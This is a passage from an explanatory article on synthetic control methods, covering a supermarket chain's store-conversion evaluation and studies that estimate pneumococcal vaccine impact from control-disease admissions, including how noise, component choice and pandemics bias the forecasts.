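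The calculation does not use the labels, so swapping them leaves the estimates unchanged. But the labels affect where to look for local shocks. If the treated stores are mostly in the east, the record tourism of spring 2021 may have raised sales at several of them much more than at the controls. That would violate the assumption that the relationship between the two groups would have stayed the same, and part of the estimated lift would come from tourism.

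If the storm had come after the conversion weeks and lowered one week's forecast by 30%, the 16-week forecast would have fallen by 1.9%, assuming sales did not recover afterwards. The snow alone would have raised the estimated lift by about 2 percentage points.

The largest treated store, TN 1, sold more than every control store in every week, so its forecast has to extrapolate. That is fairly safe if its sales rise and fall in proportion to those of the other stores. An unusual sales pattern is a bigger obstacle for this method than an unusual size. The estimate for TN 1 was much more precise than the one for TN 10, which is an ordinary size but follows a different seasonal pattern.

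### Four more regions

The company judged the first wave successful enough to extend the change to stores around Dallas, the Mississippi Delta, Atlanta and the Mid-Atlantic states. The second wave had 156 or 159 stores in total (the supplement gives both figures). Tierney and colleagues analysed each region separately:

| Region | Components in the most probable model | Estimated lift |
|---|---|---|
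| Mid-Atlantic | One | Largest, 5% to 15% at several stores |
| Atlanta | One | Moderate |
| Dallas | One | Moderate |
| Mississippi Delta | Two (probability about 80%) | Mostly none |

The Delta is the only region with mostly null results, and the only one where the two-component model was more probable. In Tennessee, adding the second component removed most of the lift. The Delta's pairing of null results with the two-component model may be a coincidence, since the change could really have failed there. But Tierney and colleagues report the second wave only for each region's most probable model, so readers can't tell whether the difference in results comes from the regions or the models. Publishing the lift under both models for all four regions would help answer this.

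The second wave did not repeat the first wave's pattern by store size. In Tennessee the larger stores gained little, but in the Mid-Atlantic region the two largest stores were among those with the biggest gains. If those gains are real, a company that had used the first wave to restrict the change to small stores would have missed them.

The design was also weaker than in Tennessee. The company converted larger stores first to bring in revenue quickly, so nearly all the treated stores were bigger than the controls. Treated and control stores were also closer together, which makes spillovers more likely. If the control stores lost 1% of their sales to the improved ones, the estimated lift would be about one percentage point too high. Tierney and colleagues saw little sign of this in the first wave, but stores were farther apart there, so that finding is weak evidence about the second.

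Including the correlations widened the interval most in Dallas, by a factor of almost 2.5, because its 11 treated stores had only three or four controls (the paper gives both figures). Dallas was also the only second-wave region where including them changed whether the interval contained zero.

With few controls, the forecast errors for treated stores are correlated even if the model is right. Suppose every store follows one shared movement with variance 1 and has independent noise with variance 1. The best forecast from $k$ controls leaves $1/(k+1)$ of the shared movement's variance unexplained, and this remainder affects all treated stores at once. With 43 controls, the correlation between two treated stores' errors is 0.02, and the interval for the average of 11 stores is 11% wider than under independence. With three controls, the correlation is 0.2 and the interval is 73% wider. The interval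 widened even more in Dallas, which suggests that its control stores captured less of the shared movement than the controls in this example.

### Why more weeks barely narrowed the interval

For each week, Tierney and colleagues also calculated what the company would have concluded if it had stopped the evaluation then. In the first wave, the estimated overall lift settled just above 2.5% after one or two weeks. Its interval included zero and hardly narrowed over the 16 weeks. For nearly every store, eight weeks would have given almost the same answer as 16.

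In an ordinary experiment, a longer evaluation would narrow the interval because random errors average out. *Synthetic Control with Weight Uncertainty* (2025) divides the error of an average effect into a part from estimation before the intervention and a part from averaging afterwards. Here, a longer evaluation reduces only the second part.

The next table adds the sources of error one at a time, for invented values close to those in the study. Weekly noise in the overall lift has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and error in the coefficients shifts every week by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 1. The relationship with the controls then drifts by a random step of 0.3 each week. The last column adds the disagreement between the two models from the earlier reconstruction, with equal weights. The entries are standard deviations of the average lift, in percentage points:

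| Weeks of evaluation | Weekly noise only | With error in the coefficients | With drift | With disagreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.26 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 2.36 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 2.28 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.33 | 2.28 |
| 52 | 0.28 | 1.04 | 1.64 | 2.47 |

If noise were the only source of uncertainty, extending the evaluation from 8 to 16 weeks would make the interval 29% narrower. With all four sources included, the extension makes no visible difference, and evaluating for a full year would widen the interval. The last week of the actual evaluation was already 24 weeks after the last training observation.

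A longer evaluation also allows more time for something unrelated to happen. *A Method of Moments Approach to Asymptotically Unbiased Synthetic Controls* (2023) warns that the risk of lasting shocks grows over time, and says that results assuming many evaluation periods are most relevant to frequent data over a moderate length of time. Daily sales would give the supermarket study more observations without lengthening it, but would reduce only the noise, which matters least after the first few weeks.

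A stable estimate suggests that the apparent gain did not fade, but it doesn't show that the estimate is correct. If the cumulative lift is the same after 16 weeks as after 8, the average lift in the second eight weeks must have been about the same as in the first eight. But a forecast that is 3.6% too low every week would produce an equally stable estimate. The one-component and two-component models can both give steady estimates, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

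### When to stop

Checking the results every week makes false alarms more likely with conventional tests. If an analyst applies a 5% test to independent errors and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm over 16 weekly checks is more than 20%. In *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, van Meer and Koning (2025) construct tests that remain valid whenever the analyst stops.

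The tests assume that, if the intervention had no effect, the gaps between actual and forecast outcomes were equally likely to come in any order. Each new gap is then equally likely to take any rank among the earlier ones. The analyst in effect makes a fair bet on each rank and multiplies the results. A series of fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the analyst can stop and report an effect at the 5% level as soon as that happens.

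For example, the analyst could multiply the stake by 1.5 if the new gap is above the median of all earlier gaps and by 0.5 if it is below. Eight weeks in a row above the median would turn a stake of 1 into 25.6, which is enough to stop. In simulations by van Meer and Koning, such tests had slightly less power than a test at a fixed date, but they could detect an effect earlier or later than that date. If neighbouring weeks have similar errors, the analyst has to group the weeks into blocks, and 16 weeks make only a few blocks.

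Tierney and colleagues are much less concerned about early stopping in Bayesian analysis. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) supports this view with a theorem that the posterior odds keep their meaning under continuous monitoring if they use all the data up to the stopping time and the stopping rule depends only on past and present events. However, *Safe Testing* (2019) notes that a purely Bayesian argument relies on adequate prior beliefs.

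Suppose an analyst gives a new idea a 50% chance of working and stops the test when the posterior probability reaches 95%. If only one in ten of the company's ideas works, the correct probability is then 68%. The supermarket model has no prior for the lift, because it forecasts only sales without the change. Stopping when its interval first excludes zero is therefore closer to repeated conventional testing than to the procedure in the theorem.

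In this study, however, repeated looks at the data are a smaller problem than the forecast itself. A stopping rule cannot correct for tourism in the Smoky Mountains or show whether to use one or two components. A test that is valid at any time would also reject if tourism or the number of components changed the gaps, and that rejection would be correct by the test's own definition.

An effect that changes over time is a better reason to keep monitoring. At store TN 7, and to a lesser extent TN 6, the cumulative lift declined almost every week. A cumulative average is slow to reflect such a decline. If lift falls steadily from 6% to zero over 16 weeks, the cumulative average is still 3% at the end. Li and colleagues designed their outcome adaptive model partly for such cases, because a model that is updated with the actual outcomes can predict how a fading effect will continue. In their own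 retail study, for the week of the intervention only, they lowered the discount factor for the trend from 0.8 to 0.7 and the one for the covariances from 0.95 to 0.85.

If the change lifts produce revenue by 2.5%, delaying its extension by eight weeks loses each waiting store a fifth of a week's produce revenue. Tierney and colleagues therefore recommend earlier decisions. In practice, however, the main delay came after the first evaluation ended, when 32 weeks passed before the second-wave stores began converting.

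The company could have learned much more from the extension. In the second wave, the stores no longer had to share a distribution centre, so the company could have chosen at random within each region which stores to convert first. The later stores would then have been a randomised control group, similar on average in size and local conditions. Converting the largest stores first brought in revenue sooner if the change worked, but it made the second wave less useful for testing whether it worked.

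## A vaccine study in which the control series are noisy

The supermarket company had unchanged stores to use as controls, but when a government vaccinates every infant in a country, no region remains to serve as one. Epidemiologists use other diseases instead. If hospitals become easier to reach or the number of very old people grows, admissions for heart disease and skin infections tend to rise along with admissions for pneumonia. A pneumonia vaccine should change only the pneumonia admissions. The unrelated conditions are called control diseases, and their monthly admissions are the control series.

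Bruhn, Hetterich and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the population-level impact of vaccines using synthetic controls*, used control diseases to evaluate pneumococcal conjugate vaccines in five countries in the Americas. These vaccines protect against some types of the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. Many other bacteria and viruses also cause pneumonia, so the vaccines are expected to reduce total pneumonia only modestly, and a background trend can easily hide the effect. Brazil introduced the vaccine for infants in 2010. Among people aged 80 and over, pneumonia admissions were then 25% above a forecast that adjusted only for the season and for total non-respiratory admissions. With control diseases in the model, the difference was −2% (95% interval −14% to +11%). The second estimate is much more believable, because vaccinating infants is very unlikely to have caused a 25% rise among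 people aged 80 and over.

The forecast is credible if the vaccine did not affect the control diseases and if pneumonia would have kept the same relationship to them without the vaccine. Other health programmes can change that relationship. Brazil began vaccinating against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, in 2006. A fall in diarrhoea admissions would lower the pneumonia forecast and hide part of the pneumococcal vaccine's benefit.

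Bronchitis and bronchiolitis can be useful controls because they follow winter epidemics much as pneumonia does. Without them, some of Bruhn and colleagues' models missed pneumonia epidemics. But pneumococcus may also cause some cases of bronchitis and bronchiolitis, and if the vaccine prevented those cases, the forecast of pneumonia without the vaccine would be too low.

### Smoothing first, then extracting a component

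Shioda, Schuck-Paim and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in Estimating the Impact of Vaccination with Sparse Data*, asked whether this approach still works in small populations, where a control disease may have only a few cases a month. They compared two ways of using the same control diseases. One was the spike-and-slab selection of CausalImpact, which looks for the few controls that best predict pneumonia. The other was their own method, which has three steps:

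1. Split each control series into a slow trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, and keep only the trend.
2. Extract the first principal component of these trends.
3. Regress pneumonia admissions before the vaccine on this component and the season, and use the component's later values to forecast admissions without the vaccine.

In simplified form, the regression is

$$\log \mathrm{E}[Y_t(0)]=\alpha_{m(t)}+b\,f_{1t},$$

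where $\alpha_{m(t)}$ is a separate level for each calendar month and $f_{1t}$ is the component. The result is a rate ratio, which divides actual admissions in the evaluation period by forecast admissions. A ratio of 0.8 means that admissions were 20% lower than forecast.

Unlike Tierney and colleagues' model, this one has a constant coefficient and always uses one component. Shioda and colleagues justified this by noting that the one component explained 75% to 90% of the variance in the trends and that the others mostly captured noise. That share is weaker evidence than it looks, because smooth series can easily resemble one another even when they are unrelated, as Onatski and Wang showed for random walks.

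### Thinning the Brazilian data

The Brazilian hospital data run from 2004 to 2014, with 2013–2014 as the evaluation period. To imitate smaller populations, Shioda and colleagues drew 100 samples from the national data at each of three rates, keeping each admission with a probability of 10%, 1% or 0.25%. Brazil has 200 million people, so the 0.25% samples represent a population of about 500,000.

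| Result | Variable selection | Smoothing and one component |
|---|---|---|
| Infants, national rate ratio | 0.72 (0.67–0.77) | 0.83 (0.71–0.96) |
| Aged 80 and over, national rate ratio | 0.95 (0.82–1.12) | 1.02 (0.88–1.18) |
| Aged 80 and over, share of states with a ratio above 1 | 46% | 32% |
| Aged 80 and over, mean squared difference between state and national ratios | 0.148 | 0.076 |
| Aged 80 and over, share of 0.25% samples whose interval contained the national ratio | 4% | 95% |

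(The brackets contain 95% intervals.)

With the full data for the oldest group, variable selection used three control diseases on average. In the 0.25% samples, it used none in 47 cases, one in 49 and two in the other four. A model with no control diseases cannot adjust for the long rise in admissions among the very old, so its estimate of the vaccine's effect includes that rise.

Selection failed just as badly for infants, choosing no controls in 88 of the 100 sparsest samples. This barely affected the estimates, because infant admissions had no strong trend to adjust for. An analyst who saw only the infant results could easily conclude that the method worked.

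### Why noise removes the trend adjustment

When a control series counts cases, we can easily estimate how much noise shrinks its coefficient. If a disease averages $m$ cases a month, chance alone gives the logarithm of the monthly count a variance of about $1/m$. Thinning the counts to 0.25% of their original size therefore multiplies this variance by 400.

Suppose that pneumonia and ten control diseases all follow one slow trend, whose logarithm has a variance of 0.01 during training. Each control disease has 20 cases a month. After training, the trend raises everything by 20%, and the vaccine has no effect. The correct rate ratio is 1, but noisy predictors give a higher one:

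| Predictor | Noise variance | Share of the true coefficient | Estimated rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1.20 |
| One control disease, monthly | 0.05 | 17% | 1.16 |
| Average of ten, monthly | 0.005 | 67% | 1.06 |
| One control disease, averaged over 12 months | 0.0042 | 71% | 1.06 |
| Average of ten, averaged over 12 months | 0.0004 | 96% | 1.01 |

Variable selection makes this problem worse. A control disease with so much noise barely improves the fit, so the prior usually sets its coefficient to exactly zero, which removes what remained of the adjustment. A principal component combines all the controls, so their noise partly cancels. In this example, neither smoothing nor combining the controls is enough alone. Shioda and colleagues likewise found that components of the unsmoothed series gave unreliable forecasts when the data were noisy.

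They also tested this explanation directly by adding the full national control series to the thinned ones available for variable selection. Suitable controls were selected again and the bias disappeared. The pneumonia data were as sparse as before, so the bias had come from noise in the controls.

Aggregating the controls has a similar effect. In *Incorporating Information on Control Diseases Across Space and Time to Improve Estimation*, Shioda, Cai and colleagues (2021) estimated how strongly pneumonia was related to diseases of the digestive system in the small state of Tocantins. The coefficient was 0.024 with monthly control data and 0.270 with quarterly data.

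### Each method was its own benchmark

Nobody knows the vaccine's true effect in Brazil, so the coverage figures of 4% and 95% do not show how accurate the methods are. Shioda and colleagues compared each method's estimates from thinned data with the same method's national estimate, which measures how much the estimates change as data become sparse. A method that ignored all control diseases would do well on this test, because random thinning leaves the proportional trend in admissions unchanged on average. Its estimates would stay close to its national estimate even if that estimate was 25% too high.

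For the oldest group, the choice of benchmark probably matters little, because the two national estimates are close and a large harmful effect is implausible. For infants, the two methods estimate that the vaccine prevented 28% and 17% of pneumonia admissions, and thinning can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

Other evidence does not establish which estimate is right. *Impact of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccines on Pneumonia Hospitalizations* (Warren, Shioda and colleagues, 2017) used variable selection to estimate a 25.5% decline among Brazilian infants. It also compared 136 areas with different levels of vaccination and found a rate ratio of 0.83, or a 17% decline, but that comparison leaves out any decline common to all areas. A study in Chile that compared individual children found 11% fewer pneumonia admissions, but it could not measure the protection that vaccinated children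 give to others. The smaller estimate seems somewhat more consistent with these figures, though the larger one remains possible.

Thinning also adds only random counting noise, whereas real small states have local epidemics and changes in their hospitals as well. The component method's mean squared error was 90% lower than that of variable selection in the 0.25% samples, but only about 50% lower across the real states. Even the comparison between states assumes that the vaccine had the same effect everywhere.

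Simulated data provide a better test because the true effect is known. Shioda and colleagues generated 120 months of data with a U-shaped trend and a true rate ratio of 0.8. The component method's 95% intervals contained the true value in 90% of data sets when the outcome started at about 80 cases a month, and in 81% when it started at about 20. The method still worked fairly well with the sparsest data, but its intervals were too narrow.

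### A test by other researchers

Wong, Kramer and colleagues (2023), in *Using LASSO Regression to Estimate the Population-Level Impact of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccines*, found much less consistent performance. They simulated pneumonia admissions from real Mexican control diseases, with a vaccine that had no effect, so the true rate ratio was 1. Each range in the table covers five sets of 100 simulations:

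| How pneumonia was generated | Component: average ratio | Component: coverage | Selection: average ratio | Selection: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 control diseases | 0.91–1.19 | 0–100% | 0.99–1.02 | 78–94% |
| From 10 control diseases | 0.87–1.23 | 0–100% | 0.99–1.01 | 87–95% |
| From 3 diseases hidden from the methods | 0.91–1.08 | 16–100% | 1.00–1.02 | 78–97% |
| From 5 control diseases, then thinned to 10% (one set) | 1.03 | 97% | 1.02 | 98% |

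Wong and colleagues suggest that one component was sometimes not enough. A single component would miss a movement that is minor among the controls, like the lake pattern among the stores. An irrelevant disease with a large trend can also push the relevant trend out of the first component. Neither study used the pneumonia data to choose the number of components, as selection by predictive likelihood would.

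The design favours methods that pick individual controls, such as the LASSO, because pneumonia depended on a few of the controls. Wong and colleagues, who recommend the LASSO, acknowledge this advantage. Its coverage was at least 96% in the first row. Their sparse test also does not examine the problem that the component method was meant to solve, because they thinned only the pneumonia admissions and left the control diseases at full size.

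Together, the two studies support using one smoothed component when the controls are very noisy and share one dominant trend with the outcome. When data are plentiful, this approach can discard information that variable selection would use.

### What later evaluations used

The component method has served mainly as a fallback. In *Declines in Pneumonia Mortality Following the Introduction of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccines*, de Oliveira, Shioda and colleagues (2020) studied child deaths in ten Latin American and Caribbean countries. They used variable selection where they could, and the component method where there were too few deaths for variable selection. In five of the countries, they estimated declines of 11% to 35%. The largest, in Peru, fell to 2% when they counted deaths with pneumonia anywhere on the record instead of only as the main cause.

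Shioda's group later looked for alternatives to the component, which is hard to interpret and may lose predictive information. In a 2021 paper, they kept individual control diseases but pooled them over longer periods or larger areas. Variable selection with unpooled data had found a significant increase in pneumonia among people aged 80 and over in 10 of 25 Brazilian states. With pooled controls, 22 to 25 states showed no detectable effect, depending on the type of pooling. One would expect this if the increases were false, although wider intervals can produce the same result. No version consistently had the smallest forecast errors in the first year after the vaccine.

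Other evaluations kept variable selection, sometimes with results that depended heavily on the training data:

- Schuck-Paim, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of pneumococcal conjugate vaccine introduction on childhood pneumonia mortality in Brazil*, used quarterly data to reduce noise. They estimated a 24% fall in deaths among children aged 3 to 23 months where many mothers had no primary education. But a placebo test before the vaccine also found declines in the poorest groups of municipalities, so part of the fall may have had other causes.
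- Kleynhans, Tempia and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated impact of the pneumococcal conjugate vaccine on pneumonia mortality*, estimated a 33% fall in deaths among South African infants. The effect disappeared when they left out 1999–2005, a period when pneumonia deaths were rising, probably because of HIV.
- Prunas, Weinberger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Impact of Meningococcal Vaccines With Synthetic Controls*, studied a much rarer disease in England and Brazil. They first checked that the method found no effect in unvaccinated children and teenagers, then estimated declines of 69% and 75% in the youngest vaccinated groups. Effects that large are much easier to separate from a background trend.

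*The impact and cost-effectiveness of introducing the 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine*, a study in Iceland, used a stacked model and also ran a synthetic control. Removing the leading control diseases from the synthetic control one by one hardly changed the estimates.

### When a pandemic moves the control diseases

A sudden event can distort the comparison. The 2009 influenza pandemic, for example, raised pneumonia admissions among young and middle-aged adults by more than the control diseases could explain. When the training period included the pandemic, Bruhn and colleagues found signs that the forecasts were too high and exaggerated the vaccine's benefit. Schuck-Paim and colleagues therefore excluded the whole pandemic year.

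COVID-19 caused a larger break, because it changed how people lived and how hospitals worked. Wong and colleagues name it as a case in which the links between pneumonia and all the control diseases might change at once. *Changes in the Incidence of Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Calgary, Canada* reports that school closures and limits on gatherings and travel in Alberta reduced other infections, including pneumococcal disease. If such measures cut pneumonia admissions by 40% and control diseases by 20%, and the two had previously moved one for one, the rate ratio would be 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and an analyst would credit the vaccine with a 25% reduction it did not cause. The analyst could not estimate the right coefficient from earlier data, because they contain no similar event.

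Several recent evaluations avoid those years. *The impact of 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine on the incidence of admissions* (Haeusler, Kagucia and colleagues, 2025) used an interrupted time series on Kenyan data ending in December 2019. *Impact of childhood 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine introduction on adult pneumonia hospitalisations* followed adults in Mongolia until February 2022, adjusting for the pandemic in one analysis and excluding the pandemic period in another. Neither analysis found a clear reduction in pneumonia.

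Ending the analysis before 2020 keeps the spring 2020 fall in admissions out of the component method only if the analyst also cuts the control series there before smoothing them. Otherwise, a smoother that uses the months before and after each point would lower the control values for late 2019. The forecast for those months would then be too low, and the vaccine would seem less effective than it was.
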